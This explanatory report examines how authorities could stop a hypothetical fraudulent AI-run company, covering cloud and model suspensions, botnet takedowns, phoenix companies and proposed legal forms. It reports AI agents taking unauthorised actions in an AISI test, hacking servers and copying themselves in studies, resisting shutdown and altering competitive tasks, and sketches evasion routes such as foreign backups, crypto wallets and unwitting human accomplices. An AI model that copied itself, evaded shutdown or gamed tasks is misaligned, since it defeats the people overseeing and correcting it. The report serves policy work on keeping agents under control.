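| A hosted model | The model provider | Suspension under the provider's terms, or a court order | Minutes |
| Or downloaded model files | Anyone who has a copy | Seizure or deletion of that copy | Days, if its location is known |
| Computing | A cloud firm, or the owner of the hardware | Suspension, a court order or a search warrant | Minutes to days |
| Stored memory | The firm or person storing it | A court order, or a receiver's instructions | Hours |
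| Credentials | The firms that issued them | Cancellation | Minutes |
| A network connection | An internet provider and a domain registrar | Suspension, or seizure of the domain | Hours to days |

Stored memory includes the agent's instructions, customer list and record of past work. Thousands of people may have the same model files, but a new copy needs the memory and passwords to continue a particular business.

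### Suspending access to a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and the customer's program sends each request over the internet. The provider's terms usually let it suspend an account for fraud without a court order. Once the account is suspended, the agent can't choose its next step, although payments it has already scheduled may still go out.

Providers use this power. In September, the Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked all the malicious activity it had identified on its platform and shared information with government authorities. This is Anthropic's own account, and it covers only activity the company noticed.

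Detection can take much longer than shutdown. In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert, but the actions had begun three days before the alert, on 25 July. AISI controlled the machines and needed nobody's permission to stop them.

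Suspending one account may stop an agent for only a few minutes if it has another account with a different provider, because many agent programs can switch models with a change of settings. The provider also has to know which account to suspend. A victim's invoice won't identify the account, but Larkspur's bank statements or the API keys on its servers might.

### Court orders to cloud firms

A receiver has the easiest route because they can act as the customer, and the cloud firm has little reason to refuse once it sees the appointment order.

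Without a receiver, an authority needs an order that binds the cloud firm. A federal injunction can bind outsiders who actively help the defendant, but the website in *Blockowicz* had not done so. Renting a server to a business every month looks more like active help, though a cloud firm could dispute that.

The All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that support their other orders, may fill some of the gap. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court used it to uphold an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much work the order would cause and whether the FBI could manage without help. An order for a cloud firm to suspend a customer whose fraudulent invoices are sent from its servers would probably meet this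 test, since such suspensions are routine.

To protect evidence before a shutdown, a government agency can use the Stored Communications Act to make a provider preserve a customer's records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order. The agency can renew the request for another 90 days, but the request doesn't stop the AI agent or let the agency read the records.

These powers are weaker abroad. A foreign cloud firm with no American office or assets can ignore an American court. Governments can ask each other for help under treaties, but this is slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A foreign host can also choose to enforce its own terms of service, which may be much quicker.

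### Identity checks for cloud customers

Banks must identify their customers, but American cloud firms have no equivalent general duty. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers. Blank Rome, a law firm, divides the proposal into three parts:

- American cloud firms and their foreign resellers would verify customers' identities.
- The department could restrict or prohibit access by certain foreign persons, or by people in certain foreign jurisdictions.
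- The firms would report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compared the checks to those other industries already use to detect fraud, theft and terrorist financing. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, relies on a March 2025 copy of the proposal and lists it as not enacted. No final rule appears to have followed.

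A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to avoid limits on shipping the chips. It should make some data centres check their customers more closely, but it does not cover a small American company that rents ordinary servers.

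Identity checks could still hinder an agent acting alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably pass the checks needed to obtain cloud computing. A company weakens this barrier because its owner can pass the check once and leave the agent with a working account. The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered Larkspur anyway, since Larkspur is an American customer.

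### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Union can act against general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie most AI agents. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a model's provider to obey its duties under the Act or reduce a serious risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with providers and can use formal powers if these fail. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected the dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and test a model before it asks for changes. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments,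 and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

This procedure would be a clumsy way to stop one fraudulent business, because the Commission would have to act against the model's developer, and withdrawing the model would cut off every other customer who relied on it. The power makes more sense when the model itself causes problems in many agents at once. The Act also gives national authorities powers over AI systems, the products people build with models, and those powers are closer to an order against a single agent.

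A recall can also be less effective for software than for a physical product. A developer can shut off a hosted model for all users. If the model is open-weight, the developer can remove the official download page, but people who already have the files can keep running and sharing them.

### Open-weight models on rented and owned hardware

If an agent uses an open-weight model on a rented server, the cloud firm can still stop it. If it runs on hardware that the company or its owner bought, the authority must find the machine and get a warrant to seize it, or cut off its electricity or internet connection.

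A model's size limits where it can run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest hosted models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and need a data centre. Open-weight models can be far smaller. Researchers at Anthropic split one of Google's, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to run the model, but together they could run it slowly. The set cost about $825, less than half of what Larkspur pays for its servers each month.

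A smaller model would probably be worse at running a company, but a fraudulent business might lose little by switching to one, because sending invoices that look genuine doesn't require a leading model.

### Botnet takedowns

Governments have already used the law to shut down software that was running on many computers at once, including the malicious software behind botnets. A botnet is a group of infected computers controlled remotely, usually through command servers that send them instructions. Authorities and companies have combined three methods against botnets.

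Civil seizure starts with a lawsuit, often against unnamed defendants. The court orders hosting firms to disable the command servers, or domain registries to hand over the web addresses that infected machines contact. A warrant for remote action lets investigators access the infected computers. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to approve this when someone has hidden a computer's location by technical means, or when a hacking case involves damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Joint international operations let police in several countries seize servers on the same day, before the operators can move them.

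| Botnet | What happened | Computers infected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | Microsoft won a civil order in October 2020 | More than 1 million since 2016 | It survived, and helped rebuild Emotet in November 2021 |
| Emotet | Police from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 | More than 1.6 million in under ten months | It returned in November 2021 |
| Qakbot | The FBI and foreign partners took control in August 2023 | More than 700,000 | New Qakbot emails appeared in December 2023 |

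Microsoft's suit against TrickBot relied partly on copyright, because the malicious software used Microsoft's code. Microsoft and its partners identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one of those. By Microsoft's count, this removed 94 percent of the botnet's critical servers within days. The seven original servers still running were infected household and office devices, so there was no hosting firm to switch them off.

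The other two operations went further by changing the infected computers. Police used Emotet's servers to send a replacement file that cut the machines off from the criminals and, on 25 April 2021, removed Emotet. The FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to servers it controlled and used them to make the infected computers download an uninstaller.

Both botnets had to be rebuilt by infecting new machines. The network firm Lumen counted about 130,000 Emotet infections in the months after its return, roughly 8 percent of the earlier figure, although the two counts used different methods. Both takedowns were substantial successes, though neither lasted. No one was arrested in the Qakbot operation, so the people who knew how to build the botnet were free to try again.

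### Takedowns of attack-for-hire sites

Better measurements exist for "booters," websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it slows or fails. In December 2018, an international operation seized 15 of them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied five months of internet traffic and found only a temporary drop in attacks. One site soon returned under a new domain name.

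A larger campaign began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023. American hosting firms and registrars, including Cloudflare and Namecheap, helped by suspending the domains and redirecting visitors to a police page. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results.

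| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Sites that returned | More than half | All |
| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20 to 40 percent | Minimal |

The seizures affected attacks for about six weeks at most. They did more lasting damage to the individual sites, whose new domains drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones. Some operators also left the market.

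Fear may explain part of that, because the campaign targeted people as well as websites. Police arrested operators, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. An earlier British campaign used search advertisements to tell people that these attacks were illegal, and cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months while they rose elsewhere. An AI-run fraud can also lose customers this way, but they are usually victims who would stop paying as soon as they understood the invoices were false.

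### Where the comparison with botnets fails

Copies of an AI agent may be harder to shut down than a botnet. Police could reach every machine in the Emotet botnet because those machines accepted updates from servers the police had captured. A copy of an agent with its own model, instructions and passwords doesn't need a command server, so anyone trying to stop such copies would have to find and disable each one separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when copies spread across many organisations, no single party has authority over all of them, although their actions may still be attributable to the organisation that deployed the first one.

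The legal basis is also different. Officials could remove botnet software from people's computers because it had been installed without permission. Larkspur pays for its servers, so the part of Rule 41 about damaged computers wouldn't apply. A warrant for remote action would have to rely on the server's location being hidden, so it wouldn't help against a server abroad whose address is known.

In other ways, an agent is easier to stop than a botnet. Botnet software can sit unnoticed on a home computer for years, whereas a capable model takes up most of a machine's memory and usually runs on hardware that somebody is billing for. An agent running a business also has to communicate with customers and collect payments, which gives investigators more places to look.

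### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The comparison matters less if agents can't make working copies of themselves. In 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks that test separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself, such as passing a bank's identity check, buying computing power and installing a model on a new machine. One leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task.

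AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 over time. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the new machine. The tasks were simplified and separate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or would try to.

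Newer tests have combined the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server in a closed network and set up a working copy of a model there. Some models refused in some runs, and the published success rates exclude those runs.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success across all runs |
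|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47, or 19% | 9 of 124, or 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48, or 33% | 16 of 59, or 27% |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 12 of 36, or 33% | 12 of 82, or 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (hosted) | 29 of 36, or 81% | 29 of 40, or 73% |

The hosted models couldn't copy themselves because their files stay with their developers, so they installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. This matters to regulators because a hosted model that does this puts its work beyond its provider's control.

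Air and colleagues also ran a chain of copies across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. One copy of Qwen3.6-27B produced a second, which produced a third, which produced a fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, or a little under an hour per copy, and a court would struggle to issue even an emergency order that fast.

That chain was a demonstration and doesn't show how often one would succeed. In separate tests of the larger Qwen3.5 model, the success rate fell from 19 percent at the first step to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If those rates are independent, a three-step chain would work about once in 1,000 attempts. The target servers also had a single known type of weakness and no defences. But the models all date from May 2026 or earlier, and each company's newer models did much better than its older ones.

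*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar prototype from the University of Toronto and its partners, a computer virus that runs open-weight models on the machines it takes over. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of smaller models. In a simulated network of eight machines, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

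Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, rejected that conclusion. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been told to spread, and that the target machines had no passwords. These are fair objections to any claim that small models can already spread by themselves. They apply less to the work of Air and colleagues, whose agents had to break in, although they too were following instructions.

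Agents might also copy themselves without being told to. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust. METR expected agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months. In some laboratory tests, models have also tried to avoid being shut down or replaced.

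AI companies have given self-copying less weight when deciding whether to release a model. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped it from the abilities that trigger its stricter security level, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

Most of these tests measure whether an agent can break into a computer. An agent that acts through a company rarely needs to, because it can rent a second server with the company's card or crypto and install its software there. Buying computing power was one of the skills models did best at on RepliBench. A court is also more likely to have to deal with an ordinary backup that someone approved months ago than with a copy that spread by hacking.

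### Larkspur's servers and its foreign backup

Suppose a court orders Larkspur's two domestic cloud firms to copy its data and then shut down its servers, and both comply within two days. The fraudulent invoices stop, but the third firm, which is abroad, still holds an inactive backup. A person with the login could start it, as could an automatic task that runs when the main servers go down, or the agent itself shortly before the shutdown.

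What the backup could do depends on the model it uses.

| Who cuts Larkspur off | If the agent uses a hosted model | If it uses an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The two domestic hosts | The backup could restart the business | The backup could restart the business |
| The hosts and the model provider | The backup could start but not choose actions without another model account | The backup could restart the business |
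| The hosts, the model provider and the foreign firm | No known copy can run | No known copy can run |

Closing the domestic servers would also cut Larkspur's costs. If the agent replaced them with one foreign server for $1,000 a month, its unfrozen ether would last 20 months instead of 10.

The receiver should therefore write to the foreign firm on the same day as the domestic firms and send it evidence of the fraud. While the foreign firm decides, the receiver can cancel the model key. Control of Larkspur's email and web domain would also make it harder for a restarted copy to reach its old customers. If the firm agrees to delete the backup, the receiver should ask for the backup's access logs before it is deleted, because they may show whether anyone has already downloaded it.

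## Stopping the agent from returning under a new company

After a court dissolves a company, the people or software behind it can usually form another within days. The new company starts with a clean record and without the old one's debts, as happened with the sugar trust and the Waters-Pierce Oil Company. The law mainly responds by punishing the humans who do this, so much of it would not work against an AI agent. Claims on the new company's money, deposits paid in advance and banks' identity checks would work better.

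### Phoenix companies

A phoenix company is a new company that carries on the business of one that closed with unpaid debts. In a typical case, a builder whose company owes £200,000 forms a second company, moves the vans, customers and phone number to it, and lets the first go into liquidation. Some restarts are honest attempts to save a viable business, but HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, calls it "abusive phoenixism" when people repeatedly use companies to evade debts or commit fraud.

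HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* puts the tax lost to phoenixism at about £750 million in 2023–24, down from £910 million in 2022–23. HMRC estimates the loss by attributing to phoenix companies a share of the tax debts it has written off or decided not to pursue. For 2022–23 those debts came to £3.8 billion. According to the accountancy firm RSM UK, HMRC first attributed 15 percent of them to phoenixism, which works out at £570 million. A Treasury minister told Parliament that by January 2026 the share was 22 percent, or £836 million (Livermore (2026), in *Insolvency*). The later rise to £910 million came mainly from adjustments to the underlying data, because debts take time to settle.

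The estimate could change again, since HMRC is still refining its method. It includes honest restarts as well as abusive ones, so it is too high as a measure of abuse. It also leaves out what phoenix companies owe to suppliers, workers and customers.

Cheap incorporation helped the practice grow. Companies House introduced online incorporation in 2011 and charged £12 until May 2024, when the fee rose to £50. A company could register and dissolve before it had to submit a tax return, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling tax evasion in high street and online retail* (2024).

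### What the law uses against people

A British court can disqualify an unfit director from running any company for two to 15 years. Since 2021, it has also been able to disqualify directors whose companies were struck off without a liquidation. A banned director who runs a company anyway commits a crime and becomes personally liable for its debts. The United States has no general equivalent, although courts and settlements can ban individuals, as Minnesota did with the president of Auto Tech Donations.

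Britain disqualified 6,274 directors between 2018–19 and 2023–24, but only seven of them for phoenixism (London Loves Business' *Losses to HMRC were 836 million in 2022-23*). Some of the others may also have run phoenix companies but been disqualified on grounds that were easier to prove.

Enforcement has since increased. The Insolvency Service obtained 110 "enforcement outcomes" related to abusive phoenixism in 2025–26, which may include more than bans. A new 50-person taskforce began work in April 2026 with £25 million over five years. Dave Magrath, who directs the service's investigations, said enforcement would not be enough without wider reforms (Scottish Legal News' *Insolvency Service to use AI to identify rogue directors*).

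British law also limits the reuse of names. Under section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986, someone who was a director in the year before a company's insolvent liquidation generally can't run a business with the same or a similar name for five years. This stops a director from trading on the old company's reputation while leaving its debts behind.

Successor liability lets creditors pursue the new company for the old one's debts. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets normally doesn't take on its debts. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to pay the debts, if the deal was in substance a merger, if the new company merely continues the old one, or if the purpose was to defraud creditors. Creditors can also ask a court to undo transfers that a company made to keep property away from them. In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. NLRB* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a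 court order could also bind a successor that took over a business to evade the order.

HMRC can also make directors personally liable for a company's tax, and did so for £97.7 million in 2025–26. It can demand a deposit, called a security, from a business that looks likely to leave tax unpaid. Securities protected £255 million that year, which met the government's £250 million target a year early. Deposits matter because HMRC recovers an average of only five pence in the pound once a company enters formal insolvency, according to RSM UK.

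### Which deterrents carry over to an agent

| Measure | Effect on a human | Effect on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification | Bars the person from running companies | Bars a human director, but the agent can work through another |
| Limits on names | Protects people who recognise the old name | Little, since a fraudulent agent would want a new name |
| Personal liability | Puts the director's own savings at risk | None, unless a human is involved |
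| Successor liability | Puts the new company's money at risk | The same, if someone can connect the two companies |
| Deposits | Takes money before the company trades | The same |

Disqualification would still have some value in Britain, where every company needs at least one human director. An agent would have to find a new person each time a court banned the last one. A Delaware LLC needs no director, so there is no post to ban anyone from.

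Successor liability depends on evidence that the businesses are connected. When people run a phoenix company, investigators can look for the same directors, premises and vehicles. An agent may leave other traces, such as identical invoice templates, a copied customer list, or a cryptocurrency payment from the old company's wallet to the new one's. The agent could easily change the template, but it can't erase the payment from a public blockchain.

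### An AI manager can't go to prison

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known version of this argument in the Financial Times in June 2026. He was responding to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who had proposed "non-human corporations" that AI agents would run with limited liability. As the law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises Harari's point, a human chief executive fears prison as well as the company's bankruptcy, while an AI can fear only the bankruptcy. English law relies on threats to managers personally, including prosecution, disqualification and liability for continuing to trade when insolvency is unavoidable.

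Harari also cited tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit, in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek altered the outcome of competitive tasks when they were likely to lose. Harari expects AI managers to treat legal systems the same way. The tests are good evidence that some models will break rules to win, but weaker evidence about how a model would respond to a credible penalty.

Milei replied that countries already punish companies without jailing them. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he argued that bankruptcy, confiscation or forced liquidation could deter an agent that "values its own survival, continuity, or resources." He added that an AI might be more cautious than a person because it could calculate the consequences of its actions more precisely.

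This reply is partly sound. Like Arbel and colleagues' case for penalties, it applies to any agent that plans ahead and wants to keep the money it uses for computing, provided that the agent expects the authority to find it and the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by breaking the law.

Larkspur LLC, the invented company with $100,000, shows how demanding that is. Suppose its agent expects a 10 percent chance each year that authorities will freeze the $80,000 they can reach. The expected loss is $8,000, equal to four fraudulent invoices of $2,000 each. If the agent first converts its stablecoin to ether, authorities can reach only the $30,000 in the bank, and the expected loss falls to $3,000, less than two invoices. Precise calculation would make this agent more willing to commit fraud. A human owner facing the same odds would also have to consider a prison sentence, which moving money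 to another wallet doesn't reduce.

Forced liquidation is a weaker threat than Milei suggests, because it ends the company but not the agent. If the agent can get another company for a few hundred dollars, it loses little in a liquidation beyond the money the liquidator finds. Milei's reply therefore works only if authorities can make it hard for the agent to return under a new company.

Harari's comparison is also too favourable to the present system, because British directors who abandoned their companies' debts had little reason to fear disqualification, let alone prison. And taking an agent's money can stop it even if the threat of losing the money did not deter it.

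### LoPucki's argument that no government can keep algorithms out

LoPucki argued in 2018 that an agent could always find another legal home. The argument has five steps:

1. A company can incorporate in one place and do business almost anywhere else, while the law of its birthplace continues to govern it.
2. A company can change its legal home without moving its property or operations.
3. Registrars generally don't know who controls the companies they register.
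4. Governments earn fees from incorporations, so they compete by asking less of founders.
5. A government that banned algorithmic control would therefore lose customers to other governments, and the algorithms would keep operating.

LoPucki identified four ways to make the move in the second step. A company can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere and dissolve, merge into a foreign company, or convert into one. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company become a local one while staying incorporated in its original jurisdiction, so it can leave quickly if either government turns hostile. Six of the eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method, while China and Japan allowed neither.

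For the third step, LoPucki drew on experiments led by researcher J.C. Sharman. Sharman's team sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that form companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. In an earlier experiment, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with stand-in directors and shareholders. The corporation then opened an account at one of the five largest US banks using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

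LoPucki also tested Delaware's records by filing an annual report for BA 230 Corporation, which has no board. The report should have named a director but didn't, and Delaware accepted the payment and listed the company as in good standing.

Delaware has a financial reason to tolerate this, because company fees and taxes supplied 27 percent of its budget in 2004. LoPucki concluded that rules against algorithmic companies would fail until nearly all jurisdictions adopted them.

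### How the argument has held up

The claim about mobility has held up well. Moving may now be unnecessary, since an agent can so easily form a fresh company instead.

US registrars know roughly as much about who owns companies as they did in 2018, when LoPucki cited an estimate that a US ownership-disclosure bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies.

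Britain, by contrast, has tightened its company registration rules without waiting for other countries to do the same. Until March 2024, the registrar, Companies House, had to accept any properly completed form, as its chief executive, Louise Smyth, explained in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tax evasion in the retail sector* (2024). It can now question and remove suspicious information, and it is checking the identities of about 7.5 million company officers. Even so, the UK government accepts that between 5 and 20 percent of registered companies may be fraudulent, according to Boswell in *Five reforms to stamp out small business tax avoidance*.

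Governments are now competing for AI-run companies. In late May 2026, Milei sent Argentina's Congress a draft law that would allow "automated companies" with no human employees (Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026)). Delaware's AIC proposal followed within days. By contrast, the website Mentat reports that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. Those laws may have little effect, because Bayern's design gives software control of an LLC without making the software a legal person.

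The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because LoPucki accepted that a government can seize a foreign company's local assets, and that a US state can exclude foreign companies if doing so doesn't interfere with interstate commerce. A country may therefore be able to stop an agent's foreign company from making money within its borders, even if it can't stop the agent from getting that company.

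Banks are the most important obstacle to an agent returning under a new company. US banks have had to identify the people behind business accounts since May 2018, so Sharman's Nevada experiment would probably be harder to repeat now. Banks apply these checks to companies from anywhere, so an agent can't avoid the checks by incorporating in a more permissive country.

Refusing to recognise foreign companies has been less effective. Some European countries traditionally required a company to incorporate where it had its headquarters. In *Centros* (1999), however, the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark. US states usually require a foreign company only to register, name a local agent and pay a fee. An online business may skip these steps until it needs to sue someone.

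Tax rules offer better evidence that a business cannot always escape a rule by changing companies. In 2021, Britain made online marketplaces responsible for the value added tax (VAT) on sales by overseas retailers. HMRC now collects at least £1.5 billion more a year, and the National Audit Office reports an estimate that evasion has fallen by about half. The marketplace still collects the tax if an overseas seller changes companies. Some sellers responded by pretending to be British, so marketplaces also have to check whether sellers who claim to be British really are.

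Tax authorities also share more information than they once did. In 2025–26, HMRC received details of more than 11 million financial accounts from 104 jurisdictions. British crypto firms have had to collect information on their users for HMRC since January 2026. These reports could show that a company holds money abroad, but not that software controls the company.

If people on the US sanctions list own at least half of a company, the sanctions cover it automatically, even if the company and its name are new. The rule is less useful against an agent, which can't own shares, so officials would have to list a human owner or identify each new company separately.

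LoPucki's premises therefore remain strong for company registration, especially in the United States. They are weaker for banking and sales through large platforms, where a government can regulate a firm that stays in its jurisdiction.

### Larkspur's return

Suppose Delaware has cancelled Larkspur's certificate and the receiver has frozen $80,000. A copy of the agent starts from the foreign backup with the remaining $20,000 in ether and sets out to form a new company, Fernhill LLC. The costs and times below are estimates.

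| Step | Cost | Time | Who must prove their identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the papers and hire a registered agent | $200 | One or two days | Usually nobody, as far as the state is concerned |
| Get an EIN | Free | Minutes | The form needs a person's name and taxpayer number |
| Open a bank account | Free | Several days | A person, with photo identification and often a selfie |
| Create a self-held wallet | Free | Seconds | Nobody |

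The agent could probably form Fernhill without human help, although the registered agent might ask for identification and the state expects a human contact. The next step would be harder. The agent might find the old owner's taxpayer number in Larkspur's files, but using it would be identity fraud. The bank's check would be harder still because it requires a live photograph of a person who isn't present. A convincing fake might pass, so stopping the agent depends more on the quality of that check than on anything in Delaware's records.

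Without a bank account, Fernhill could still ask customers to pay in crypto. Many businesses would hesitate to do so, which would cut the agent's income. The agent might do better by operating without a company.

A human accomplice removes most of these obstacles. The accomplice supplies a name and taxpayer number, takes the selfie and becomes Fernhill's owner. If the accomplice charges $1,000, returning under a new company costs about $1,500 in the first year, including Delaware's $300 annual tax. That leaves the agent $18,500, enough to rent one foreign server at $1,000 a month for a year and a half. The same person could open several companies and keep some in reserve.

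But the state can also punish the accomplice. Knowingly opening an account for a fraudulent business can lead to prison, and the bank's records would show investigators who opened it. LoPucki notes that front men usually confess when the police confront them. The accomplice could then identify Fernhill's other accounts and any companies in reserve.

The agent might instead recruit someone who doesn't understand the scheme, for example by advertising a part-time job as a company representative. The threat of prison does little to deter someone who thinks the job is genuine. That person would probably cooperate once the police explained the fraud, but might not know where the agent runs.

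The receiver can prepare for the agent's return by watching Larkspur's old wallet. If ether moves from it to Fernhill, the public ledger would support a claim that Fernhill holds Larkspur's property or merely continues its business. The receiver could then ask a court to freeze Fernhill's bank account without proving the whole fraud again.

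## Proposals to build termination into the legal form

Larkspur's agent could return as Fernhill because dissolving a company doesn't switch off the software that ran it. Three proposals would connect a company and its software more closely. An "A-corp" would need a digital certificate for every legal act, so losing the certificate would stop it from doing ordinary business. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture would cancel an agent's permissions, and those of its sub-agents, in one step. A third design would put a human-controlled holding company above the AI-run company. Some US states have instead passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. These measures all work best when the owner cooperates, and they do little about an agent that never joins such a scheme.

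### When a court should shut an agent down

In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Lemley and Casey call shutting down a robot the "robot death penalty," and they count software such as chatbots as robots. They think a court could probably order a shutdown over the owner's objection, much as courts order dangerous dogs killed or unsafe machines turned off. But shutting down software can hurt people who did nothing wrong.

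Shutdown is attractive because an order to behave better is hard to write. A US court has to describe the required conduct specifically and can't just order a defendant to obey the law. For a self-driving car, Lemley and Casey imagine an order to stop when the chance of a pedestrian entering the junction exceeds 0.2 percent. A judge would struggle to write an equally exact rule for separating Larkspur's false invoices from genuine ones. Shutdown avoids this problem and lets engineers find out what went wrong without risking more harm.

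A system that learns from experience may have developed valuable abilities along with harmful ones, and shutting it down loses both. Lemley and Casey would therefore require strong evidence that the system does more harm than good, and would look for a less intrusive fix before shutting it down.

They also argue that stopping one copy makes little sense if others run the same code, so an order should normally cover every copy. That is reasonable for a faulty driving program but would go too far against an agent built on a popular model, because thousands of honest businesses may also use it. An order against Larkspur should cover the agent's own program, instructions and memory, wherever they are.

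Some copies may belong to people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Courts have sometimes ordered companies to alter products that customers already have, as a federal court in Texas did in *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2006), a patent case about video recorders. Lemley and Casey accept some such orders but think an update that disables a person's entire product goes too far. Courts generally can't take property from people who have had no chance to object.

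A shutdown is also reversible if someone keeps a copy of the agent. This protects owners if a court makes a mistake, and engineers may be able to go back to a version that worked. But someone could also use the copy to restart a fraudulent agent. A court could let a receiver keep one copy offline until the time for appeals has passed, and then order its deletion.

### Certificates for algorithmic corporations

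Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp (algorithmic corporation), a company owned by humans and run by AI. Its owners would have to disclose their ownership, and a change of owner would take effect only after it was publicly recorded.

The A-corp's managing agent would sign the company's acts with a secret digital key. A public registry would list a matching key that anyone could use to check the signature. An act without a valid signature would not legally be the A-corp's act. The managing agent could also issue tokens with narrower powers, so that one sub-agent could spend up to $100 while another could only read settings. A bank or supplier could check a signature and its limits in well under a second, much as web browsers check that a website is genuine.

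The managing agent of an A-corp could cancel a sub-agent's token, and the human owner could withdraw the A-corp's money and wind it up. A state could confiscate the A-corp's assets or dissolve it. Arbel and colleagues focus on how certificates would work and say less about how a state would withdraw one, though the registrar could presumably mark the public key as invalid. That power would matter if someone stole the secret key, because the thief could spend the A-corp's assets and the A-corp couldn't disown the payments.

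If Larkspur were an A-corp and the registrar withdrew its certificate, its bank would refuse new payments, and firms that checked certificates would refuse new contracts. But its servers would keep running as long as someone paid for them, and its ether could still be transferred.

The certificate rule could also leave some victims worse off. If an uncertified act isn't the company's act, a customer whom the agent defrauds through such an act might have no claim against the A-corp. The owner could still be liable for negligence, but lawmakers would do better to add a fraud exception to the rule.

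Arbel and colleagues would count the dissolution of an A-corp as "genuine shutdown" even if copies of its model survived. They compare model files without resources to DNA in a test tube. A copy with no A-corp couldn't hold property or make enforceable contracts, so it would have trouble buying computing power. Their definition is easy to apply, because a register shows whether the company exists, but it doesn't require the AI to stop running. A copy could continue on stolen computing power, on cheap hardware like the TV boxes in Anthropic's tests, or on a server whose owner accepts crypto without checking who the customer is.

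The most serious safety objection is that an A-corp would give a dangerous agent money and legal powers. The agent might behave well for years and turn against people only once it had enough of both, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would make it collect them where officials could see and confiscate them. They add that an agent profiting from lawful trade would have more to lose by breaking the law, and that other A-corps would have reasons to help stop it.

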